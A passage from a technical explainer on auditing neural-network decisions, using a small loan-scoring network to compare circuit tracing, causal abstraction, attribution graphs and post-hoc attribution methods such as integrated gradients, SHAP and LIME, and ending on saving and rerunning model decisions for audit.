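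All but five of these circuits contain parts that an auditor could delete without changing the output. The five are v1 alone and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. Suppose x1 records the applicant's sex and x2 records whether the applicant repaid an earlier loan. According to the circuit with v1, the network copies the repayment record and ignores sex. According to the circuit with v2 and v4, it calculates a value from sex and repayment, then uses sex again to cancel its effect. An auditor who has to report whether the network used the applicant's sex would get opposite answers from two circuits with perfect scores.

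An auditor who chooses the smallest circuit will pick v1, but the network computes all six values, and v1's small size doesn't make the other five irrelevant. The stricter test from the previous section, which removes only some of the parts outside the path, rejects this circuit. Keeping v1 and v2 while removing the rest gives x2 XOR x1, which is wrong for half of the inputs. Only two of the 16 circuits pass every such test, the full network and the one that leaves out v6. The stricter test therefore gives an almost unique answer, but it requires the auditor to read nearly the whole network.

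Training with few connections might remove v2 to v5, since they use weights without improving the output. But auditors cannot rely on this, because repeated pruning runs on weight-sparse models also found circuits that worked in different ways.

### When any algorithm fits

Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network, instead of finding a circuit and then interpreting it. In this approach, called causal abstraction, they often compare the algorithm with the network by swapping intermediate results. For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A possible algorithm works out whether the giver was the first or the second person named, then answers with the other person. The researcher takes the activations that supposedly hold this intermediate result from a text in which the first person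 is the giver, and inserts them when the model processes the original text. The model should now answer "Kristi". The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Since a concept may be spread over many neurons, researchers usually train an alignment map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, rather than swapping neurons directly. They then swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back. Most use a linear map, which can rotate or flip the coordinates but not bend them. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

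Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without the limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof mainly assumes that the activations in every layer still identify the input exactly, and that every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output. An unrestricted map can then recover the input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. Because the map itself computes the algorithm's answer, the match reveals nothing about the network.

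Their experiments confirm that this can happen in practice. They tested the algorithm for Juana and Kristi with a non-linear map on Pythia, a family of open language models. Accuracy reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. A larger Pythia model could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the strongest map scored nearly perfectly throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely.

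The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it from limited data. In another task, accuracy for one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained. Accuracy was low when they trained a map on texts with one set of names and tested it on texts with entirely different names.

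These failures suggest that an auditor could make the claim meaningful again by fixing the kind of map in advance, testing it on names or applicants not used to train it, and repeating the procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores just as well, the match comes from the map. These steps don't fully settle which maps to allow. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps on intuition but say they can't justify the preference formally, and even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

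Sparse training probably helps more here than with any other limit. A circuit made of single neurons and weights needs no map, so the auditor can't produce a fit by training one. But the auditor still has to describe what each neuron does, and a description with enough exceptions could fit almost any neuron, so each description has to be tested on new inputs.

### How hard the search is

A token in the Sparse Transformer has only 40 active MLP neurons, but they form about a trillion possible subsets. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take 35 years. Researchers instead use searches that skip most subsets, and complexity theory can establish whether any faster method could guarantee the best answer.

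In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many versions of circuit discovery in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), including finding a smallest circuit, are NP-hard or harder. A fast method that solved an NP-hard problem in every case would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Many of the circuit discovery problems stay hard even when the network has few layers or an approximate answer would do.

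These results concern the worst case. Researchers prove them by constructing networks in which finding the smallest circuit amounts to solving a problem already known to be hard, and a network trained on loan applications may be nothing like those. An ordinary search may still find the smallest circuit in a particular model. But the results do mean that nobody should expect a tool to find it quickly in every model, and that an auditor can't assume a circuit is the smallest just because a search stopped there.

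Limiting the connections per neuron doesn't guarantee an easier search either. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma, 2020) considers circuits of simple on-off neurons, as in neuroscience, and shows that finding the smallest set of neurons sufficient for a behaviour is extremely hard in the worst case, even if each neuron has a limited number of connections. The proof relies on the fact that simulating such a circuit can itself be very hard. A network without loops finishes in a single pass, so this result does not carry over directly to one forward pass of a transformer. Sparsity can still make the search much easier in practice, because there are fewer active units to choose from.

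An auditor can also accept a circuit that isn't the smallest possible. In a simple search, the auditor tests each part once and deletes it if the circuit works without it. For a thousand parts, this takes a thousand tests. Repeating the search until no single part can be removed may take up to about a million tests, and the resulting circuit may still be larger than necessary. In the XOR example, the circuit of v1, v2 and v3 fails if the auditor removes any one of them, but it works perfectly if the auditor removes both v2 and v3.

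Adolfi and colleagues found a goal that takes much less computation to reach, a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one part whose removal breaks it. The auditor lists the parts in any order. With none of them the circuit fails, and with all of them it works, so at some point in the list adding one part must turn failure into success. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a point in about ten tests for a thousand parts, or twenty for a million. The parts up to and including that one form the circuit. The auditor then knows that this circuit can't work without the last part added, but any number of the others may be useless.

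Hadad and colleagues show that if adding parts never breaks a working circuit, the simple one-pass search always ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed without breaking it. Adding parts can break a working circuit in the lender's four-unit network under zero ablation, because h1 alone approves the first applicant but adding h3 reverses the decision. Hadad and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a strict enough definition of "working" prevents this. The circuit has to match the full network for every input in a continuous region, and for every value that the removed parts can take on inputs from a region at least as large.

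To check such a claim, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A program called a verifier then tries to prove mathematically that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount. They compared circuits verified this way with circuits tested only on sample images. The proofs covered small changes to the input, with all removed parts set to zero.

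| Images | Search time with samples | Search time with proofs | Average circuit size, samples and proofs | Sample-tested circuits that held for all small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes | 12.6 and 15.8 neurons | 19.2% |
| Small photographs | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes | 16.5 and 19.2 filters | 46.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes | 28.9 and 29.6 filters | 27.6% |
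| Taxiing aircraft | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes | 5.8 and 6.8 filters | 9.5% |

(A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.)

The circuits with proofs were only slightly larger, so in these networks a strong guarantee did not make the path much harder to read. However, they took 2,000 to 18,000 times as much computing time. The networks were small image classifiers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. An auditor might be able to use verifiers on a small credit-scoring network, but not on a large language model.

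### Adding numbers without a rule for addition

Even if an auditor finds the only path and proves that it's correct, there may be no short way to describe it. In the best-known case, Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 had separate paths for the size of the sum and its last digit, and nothing in it resembled the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

A collection of rough rules can give an exact answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that each rule adds one point to every answer it allows for 36 + 59.

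| Rule | Answers it supports |
|---|---|
| A number in the thirties plus one in the fifties | 80 to 98 |
| A number near 36 plus one near 60 | 90 to 99 |
| A last digit of 6 plus a last digit of 9 | Numbers ending in 5 |
| An even number plus an odd one | Odd numbers |

Only 95 gets all four points, so the model answers 95. Removing the first or last rule doesn't change the answer, but removing either of the middle two produces a tie. An auditor could understand every rule in the table within a minute. But 12 + 7 would need different rules, and to explain how the model adds in general, the auditor might have to list hundreds of them. Summarizing the method as "the model added the two numbers" would be misleading, even though the answer is the correct sum, because the auditor couldn't use that summary to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

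A loan decision could work the same way, with 200 considerations that each move the score slightly. The auditor could still group them and report, for example, that units responding to income supplied 60% of the total. This summary is fair as long as the contributions simply add up. If one unit's effect depends on another, each group's share depends on the order in which the auditor removes the groups.

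Larger models may spread their computation more widely. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used transcoder features to trace how Qwen-3 models extract facts from a conversation. They removed the features that recurred most often in their graphs and measured how much more this changed the probability of the expected token than removing random features did. In the 4-billion-weight model, removing ten features had an effect of 0.70, and removing 100 raised it only to 0.72. In the 8-billion-weight model, the effect rose from 0.22 with ten features to 0.36 with 100. The 14-billion-weight model was in between, at 0.35 for ten features and 0.43 for 50. They conclude that the larger models use more features for the same task. However, all the transcoders had the same number of features, so those for the larger models may simply have fit less well.

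A limit like the Sparse Transformer's prevents a single step from spreading across too many neurons. But different inputs can use different neurons, so the trace of one sum would be short, while the list of rules for all sums could be as long as it would be without the limit. Training under such a limit might also produce a simpler method of adding, or a model that adds badly, and experiments would be needed to find out which.

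### Decisions spread over thousands of tokens

An attribution graph explains one token. If a model writes a 1,000-token assessment of a loan application, the auditor needs 1,000 graphs to cover it, each typically with hundreds of nodes after pruning. Tracing only the token that states the decision can leave out the reasons for it, even if the trace is short, readable and faithful. For example, if the assessment says "the application should be refused" and the model then fills in a form with "refuse", the graph for "refuse" may show little more than the model copying its own conclusion.

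Long inputs also make paths harder to trace, because an attention head can carry information from any token to itself or a later one. That gives 55 possible routes for ten tokens and about 12.5 million for 5,000. Automatic searches usually avoid tracking each route by adding up each connection's effect over all positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out that a connection with an effect of +100 at one token and −100 at another then totals zero, and the search discards it. They ranked GPT-2's connections on the Mary and John task with and without this cancellation. The top 1% differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the sample of prompts.

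Haklay and colleagues instead score every position separately. On the sentences about the years a war lasted, this reached similar sufficiency scores with orders of magnitude fewer connections. To compare texts of different lengths, they divide each one into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can write and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits did about as well as those based on human labels. An auditor could label the parts of a loan file as income, debts and employment history in the same way. The method assumes that the parts come in the same order in every file, which is reasonable for forms but less so for letters. It still explains only the next token.

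Mao and colleagues traced an agent that calls a language model several times and remembers facts about a user between conversations. One call extracts facts, a second decides whether to add, change or delete stored facts, and a third answers questions from what is stored. A mistake in an early call may surface only much later. In one example, the smallest Qwen-3 model overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking.

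Mao and colleagues made 200 graphs for each type of call, each starting from the point where the model was about to write the important token, such as "UPDATE" or "DELETE", and looked for features that recurred. They used the differences between the groups of features to build a test that identifies which call caused a wrong answer. The test was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model given only the system's written record, so looking inside the model added about three percentage points. That gain is useful if a mistake would be serious, but the test identifies the faulty call without explaining what went wrong in it. They also built their circuits only from calls that had succeeded, which may be a poor guide to how calls fail.

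In such a system, information passes from one call to the next as text, which the auditor can read without special tools. Reasoning that a model writes down before it answers is also readable text, so an auditor can test it one sentence at a time by ablation. Suppose the model wrote "the applicant has changed jobs three times". The auditor deletes that sentence and everything after it, then has the model continue 100 times without letting it make the same point. If the model refuses the loan in 40 of these continuations, compared with 85 of 100 when the sentence stays, the sentence made a refusal much more likely.

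This gives the auditor a path through the text, but not the path inside the model from one sentence to the next. The written reasons may also differ from the computation that produced the decision. If reading the application had already determined the refusal, the model could replace a deleted reason with another and refuse just as often, which would be another example of self-repair. Because models usually choose each token partly at random, even an unaltered rerun may take a different route to the same decision, or reach a different decision.

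Even with sparse training, a long text produces a long log. For a 1,000-token assessment, the Sparse Transformer's log would hold 40,000 neuron-activation pairs. An auditor could easily look up any one of them, but would still have to work out which few of the 1,000 tokens to examine.

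## How tracing compares with post-hoc attribution

An auditor who has to find the few important tokens in a long text could use post-hoc attribution instead of tracing the network. Post-hoc attribution methods score each part of the input for its contribution to one output. They work on a trained model of any design, and their results are much shorter than a trace.

The lender's network is again small enough to check them by hand. It gave a score of 4 to the applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1. For income x1 and debt x2, the score is 3·x1 − 3·x2 − 2 when income exceeds debt and 4·x1 − 4·x2 − 2 when debt exceeds income.

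### Scoring the applicant's income and debt

The simplest methods use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as one input rises. For this applicant, the gradient is 3 for income and −3 for debt. A method called gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which gives +9 for income and −3 for debt.

Both methods fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

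Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

IGi = (xi − xi′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂xi dα

Here F is the model's output, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example where the output levels off, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so x gets an attribution of 2 · ½ = 1, the full change in the output.

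For the loan, take an applicant with no income and no debt as the baseline. That applicant scores −2, so the method has 6 points to distribute. Income exceeds debt all along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the gradient stays at 3 and −3. Integrated gradients therefore give income 3 · 3 = +9 and debt 1 · (−3) = −3, which add up to 6. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. (Gradient times input gives the same result here only because the gradient never changes along the line.)

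Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. The method switches inputs from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over all possible orders:

φi = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their real values. With two inputs, there are four combinations.

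| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 0 | 1 | −6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |

If income comes first, it adds 9 and debt then subtracts 3. If debt comes first, it subtracts 4 and income then adds 10. The averages are +9.5 for income and −3.5 for debt, which again add up to 6.

The two methods differ because the Shapley calculation evaluates the network on an applicant with no income and a debt of 1. For that applicant, h1 is off and h4, which is off for the real applicant, is on. The score is −6, one point lower than the −5 given by the real applicant's formula. Shapley values split that point between the two inputs, while the straight line does not pass through the region where h4 is active.

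*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to any model. SHAP averages over the values that the missing inputs could have, instead of using one baseline applicant. Strictly, it should use only values that are plausible given the known inputs, but in practice it often treats the inputs as independent. An exact calculation needs every combination of inputs, which is over a million for 20 inputs, so Kernel SHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of combinations.

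Kernel SHAP builds on LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had introduced a year earlier. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula g to the results by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the model's output for copy z and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. It also limits how many inputs the formula may use. Suppose LIME uses the four applicants in the table, with a weight of 1 for the real applicant, 1/4 for those with one input changed, and 1/16 for the one with both changed. The best formula then gives income +9.8 and debt −3.2. These add up to 6.6, because LIME doesn't require the scores to match the output exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular choice of weights turns LIME's calculation into Shapley values.

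Mathematics doesn't settle which set of scores is right. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy one list of reasonable requirements. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar claim for integrated gradients. Others found counterexamples, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved that integrated gradients are the only method that satisfies certain other lists. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients credit only the smaller input, while Shapley values credit both equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

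The baseline matters even more. If the baseline is the second applicant, who has an income of 2 and a debt of 3, integrated gradients distribute 10 points, about +3.3 to income and +6.7 to debt. Debt now counts toward the approval because the first applicant owes less than the second. Both answers are correct, but an auditor who reports either one without the baseline could badly mislead the applicant.

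### What input scores leave out

None of these scores reveals that h2 and h3 cancel each other for the first applicant. They can't, because they depend only on how the output responds to the inputs. Consider another network with just two hidden units:

score = 3·ReLU(x1 − x2) − 4·ReLU(x2 − x1) − 2

It gives every real applicant the same score as the lender's network, so all the methods above give it the same attributions, even though it contains nothing like h2 or h3. Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to match when two networks compute the same function, and they call this implementation invariance. They argue that attributions shouldn't depend on irrelevant details of how a network is built.

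Post-hoc attribution methods clearly give the right answer to some questions. The earlier network of six parts combined by XOR used the applicant's sex in several places, but these uses cancelled out, so its output always equalled the repayment record. Integrated gradients and Shapley values would both give sex a score of zero. An applicant who asks whether a different sex would have changed the decision therefore gets the correct answer. Two of the circuits for that network, by contrast, supported opposite answers about whether it used sex. But an auditor may want to know whether the network computes anything from sex, perhaps because retraining could disturb the cancellation, and the zero score can't settle that. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction between sensitivity to inputs and the mechanism that computes the answer.

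### Explaining a network with random weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They used image classifiers, for which attribution methods produce saliency maps that highlight the highest-scoring pixels. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

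Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed. Its maps stayed the same when the researchers randomised the weights, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. But the bird in the photograph was still visible in the maps after they had randomised many layers, because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel has the value 0 and gets a score of 0 from any network, so the map always shows the digit. A map that highlights the right object is therefore weak evidence that the network used it.

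*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Maps from trained networks highlighted the relevant object and looked different from maps of a random network, and even guided backpropagation passed. Its failure on the original test therefore doesn't show that it always ignores the network, and an auditor should run the test on the kind of input in question.

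Tracing has the same problem. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment with sparse autoencoders, which learn the features used in many traces. When researchers kept the features' directions close to their random starting values, the autoencoders still scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Predicting what a change would do

Many people read a positive score for income as meaning that a higher income would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this doesn't follow. (The journal PNAS published the work in 2024.)

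Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give the same attributions for two networks that respond differently to a change in input. Suppose each network's only input is income, with a baseline of 0, and an applicant has an income of 3. The first network's score is twice the income. The second network's score rises by 4 per unit until income reaches 2, then falls by 2 per unit. Both networks give a score of 0 at the baseline and 6 for the applicant, so both methods attribute +6 to income in each network. But if the applicant's income rises to 4, the first score rises to 8 and the second falls to 4.

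The theorem covers any method that is complete and also linear, which means that when a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Suppose an auditor uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as an input increases. Let sensitivity be the auditor's chance of a correct answer for the least favourable rising model, and specificity the same for the least favourable falling one. Then

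specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and the auditor could do as well by tossing a coin. The proof shows that for any score and any behaviour near the applicant, there is a model that has both. It requires models flexible enough to bend, as ReLU networks are, and a baseline at some distance from the applicant. It doesn't apply to purely linear models, whose attributions do reveal their behaviour.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem might matter little if trained networks rarely resembled the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data (one on credit approval) and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range to measure how the output responded. They then tried to predict from the attributions whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether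 the output was sensitive to that input at all.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, though they also failed in many cases. On images, no method did much better than chance. The simpler methods probably have an advantage here because the test concerned small changes, and they use only the model's behaviour near the example. SHAP and integrated gradients instead explain how the output came to differ from the baseline's.

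An auditor who wants to know the effect of a change can make the change and run the model again. With an income of 3, the first applicant's score is 7 − 3·x2, where x2 is debt, and the lender approves anything above 1.5. Trying different debts shows that the approval holds until debt reaches about 1.83, a threshold that none of the attributions contain. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach for well-defined questions. In one example with ten inputs and a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which the model reacts to a small change, with no false alarms. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together.

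### Disagreement between methods

Auditors may not be able to rely on agreement among post-hoc attribution methods, because the methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy favored refusal according to one explanation and approval according to another.

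Krishna and colleagues compared six post-hoc attribution methods on four datasets. One held records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs for each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The disagreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and smoothed gradients, which scored pixels, were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

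Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' records, plain gradients agreed with smoothed gradients, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. In the loan network, the gradients for income and debt are equally large, yet income contributes three times as much relative to the baseline of zero. The danger is that people don't know what each method measures. In 86% of responses to a survey by Krishna and colleagues, practitioners said they resolved disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or had no way of deciding.

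*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree about them. This may produce simpler models, but once developers train for agreement, it is no longer independent evidence that an explanation is right. People can also manipulate attributions so that a model appears to rely on acceptable inputs.

Attributions can also change between versions of the same model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers inputs that rise and fall together, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. One trained model may rely mostly on the first and another mostly on the second, with equally good predictions. A ranking of inputs that is true to each model must therefore change when the lender retrains. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and recommends averaging attributions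 over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties.

This preprint calls for some caution because it describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both. Averaging across 25 models is also the wrong way to explain one decision, because a single model made that decision and the other 24 may have used different inputs. Caraker and colleagues themselves say that SHAP computes correct values for each model. Their result matters more to a regulator who wants to draw conclusions about a lender's whole approach from a single trained model.

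### What newer tests add

Recent work has mostly refined what it means for an attribution to be correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure this in ways that aren't equivalent. Some remove the inputs with the highest scores and record how far the output falls, while others keep only those inputs. These tests resemble the necessity and sufficiency tests for circuits. A third test is whether the scores add up to the change in output, which complete methods pass automatically.

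*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for attribution scores. The scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changed inputs must be of a kind that the model saw in training. Gradients fail the first condition, and methods that delete or replace inputs often fail the second. Both problems appear in the loan network. An auditor who saw a gradient of 3 would expect the score to fall by 9 if the applicant lost all income, but it falls by 10. The lender may also never have trained the network on anyone with debts and no income, so its output for such an applicant might be meaningless. The proposed solution is to train the model on partly hidden inputs, but this gives up one of attribution's main advantages, that it works on any finished model.

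*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied three attribution methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT) to networks that plan delivery routes. Altering only the location with the highest attribution score changed the decision about half of the time in trained networks, compared with 12% to 27% in networks with random weights, so the scores reflected something the networks had learned. The three methods did almost equally well on this test but highlighted different kinds of input information. A good test result therefore doesn't identify a single correct explanation, just as several circuits can pass the same sufficiency test.

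The fairest comparison would run tracing and attribution on the same networks, with mechanisms known in advance. Published tests do only part of this. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the words in the input. Single sentiment words were inserted or removed, so the change was known. The scores identified the affected features better than chance for insertions but not for removals. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, supports using attribution methods to find circuits but casts doubt on how much sparse autoencoders help locate known causal variables. Neither paper shows whether a trace or an input score would serve an auditor better on the same decision.

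### What attribution does well

Despite these problems, attribution is very useful for finding obvious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on new posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from the headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. An auditor can see from this that the classifier won't work elsewhere, without tracing the model's internals.

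Post-hoc attribution also takes little computation. Integrated gradients take 20 to 300 gradient calculations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image classifier. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's outputs, so an outside auditor could use them without access to the weights if the company permits enough queries.

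Finally, post-hoc attribution gives answers about things the applicant knows. An applicant can understand "Your income added 9 points compared with having no income or debt", but not the activation of h3. Whatever a lender has to disclose, most refused applicants will ask about their income, debts or payment history. A trace is necessary to show how the model combined those facts, or whether it inferred something that isn't in the inputs, such as an illness.

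### Attribution inside the network

The same formulas work on hidden units, so tracing and attribution overlap. With the (0, 0) applicant as the baseline, integrated gradients give h1 +4, h2 +4, h3 −2 and h4 0. The score for h3 is −2 rather than −4 because h3 already has a value of 2 at the baseline. With the second applicant as the baseline, the scores are +4, −1, +4 and +3, which equal the changes from copying the units across one at a time. They match because the network adds up its hidden units. In a deep network, the two methods can differ.

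In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients this way on ResNet-50, an image classifier. A hidden unit's activation after a ReLU is never negative, but its contribution can be, so a log of activations doesn't show which units support the answer and which oppose it. The team grouped channels (sets of units that detect the same pattern at different places in the image) by how they contributed together across 50,000 images. For the class "black widow", removing the most important 2% of channels greatly reduced accuracy on that spider and had little effect on other classes. Choosing channels by contribution worked better than choosing them by activation. These tests concern whole classes of images, so they don't establish that the same channels determined the answer for any one image.

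The edges in an attribution graph come from a method closely related to gradient times input, and they share some of its faults. An inactive feature gets no credit, just as h4 gets none for the first applicant. The graph also describes the model's behaviour around one prompt, and that description may not hold after a larger change. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces an image generator, therefore checks its graphs much as Ameisen and colleagues did, by ablating influential features in the original model.

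*Mechanist* (2026) lists a widely used circuit search that scores each connection with integrated gradients instead of removing connections one by one. This is probably the best use of attribution in tracing, because the scores quickly narrow millions of connections to a short list, and ablation then shows which of them mattered. The paper also recommends reporting how much computation Shapley estimates require and their approximation error along with the scores, and auditors could ask for the same information about circuit searches.

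Input scores avoid two problems with learned features. First, an input such as the applicant's income already has a name, while learned features have to be named by someone. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) notes that many still need labels after researchers have pruned the graph. Second, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that learned features aren't the only way to divide up a model's activity, so another set could give a different path.

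| | Log of active units or experts | Weight-sparse circuit | Attribution graph | Input attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Which parts ran? | Which few connections carry out this task? | Which internal steps led to this token? | Which inputs moved the output away from the baseline? |
| Access needed | Activations during the run | All weights of a model trained to be sparse | All weights and activations, plus a trained substitute | Outputs alone for LIME and Kernel SHAP, gradients for integrated gradients |
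| Cost | Little beyond storage | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of a dense model, then about a day of work per circuit | Up to thousands of chip-hours per model, then labelling for each graph | From a few dozen to many thousands of runs per decision |
| How to test it | Switch off the active parts | Keep or remove the circuit, then predict mistakes on new inputs | Change features in the original model | Change the inputs, and repeat on a network with random weights |
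| Typical failure | Many active parts had no effect on the output | The search finds a circuit that the full model doesn't use | The path ends in an error term, or the substitute takes another route | The scores depend on the baseline and hide what happened inside |

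## What an audit by tracing would require

Suppose a lender uses a large language model to read loan applications and write the decisions, and the model rejects a man whose application mentions a long hospital stay. He believes the model rejected him because of his illness, while the lender says the reason was his debts. The auditor should first delete the hospital stay and run the application again, which requires no tracing. If the model still rejects him, it may have inferred the illness from something else, such as a six-month gap in his employment, and the auditor has a reason to look inside the model.

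### Saving the decision

An auditor can trace the decision only if someone kept enough information to run the model again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check that a company ran the model it claims it did. The method requires knowing the model's weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the random seed, which is the number a program uses to generate its random choices. The lender also has to keep the full input, including any instructions it added that the applicant never saw.

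A saved conversation may differ from what the model received, because software often rewrites messages between turns, for example by dropping the model's earlier reasoning. *Miles v0.1* (RadixArk, 2026), which describes a system for training language models, warns that the system's loosest setting for matching old messages with new ones can leave a record of a tool call that the model never made. An auditor with such a record might trace how the model used a credit report that it never requested. To prevent this, RadixArk saves the token numbers as the model reads and writes them.

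The seed matters because chance can decide a close case. Many serving programs choose the next token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total:

chosen token = the one with the largest (score + T · noise)

Here T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters, and the seed determines the noise. Suppose "approve" has a score of 2.0 and "refuse" a score of 1.8, with T = 1 and noise of 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the model refuses. Across seeds, however, it would refuse only 45% of the time with these scores. A path through the network can explain why the scores were close but not why the model refused, because the same path leads to an approval more often than not.

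### Running the model again

Setting the temperature to zero removes the noise, but the model can still give different answers to the same input. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Language models often run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the two smaller numbers one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back down to 1.

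In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests that the chips process together). At one point in an answer, one model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. The length of one reasoning model's answers to competition problems had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens across these setups.

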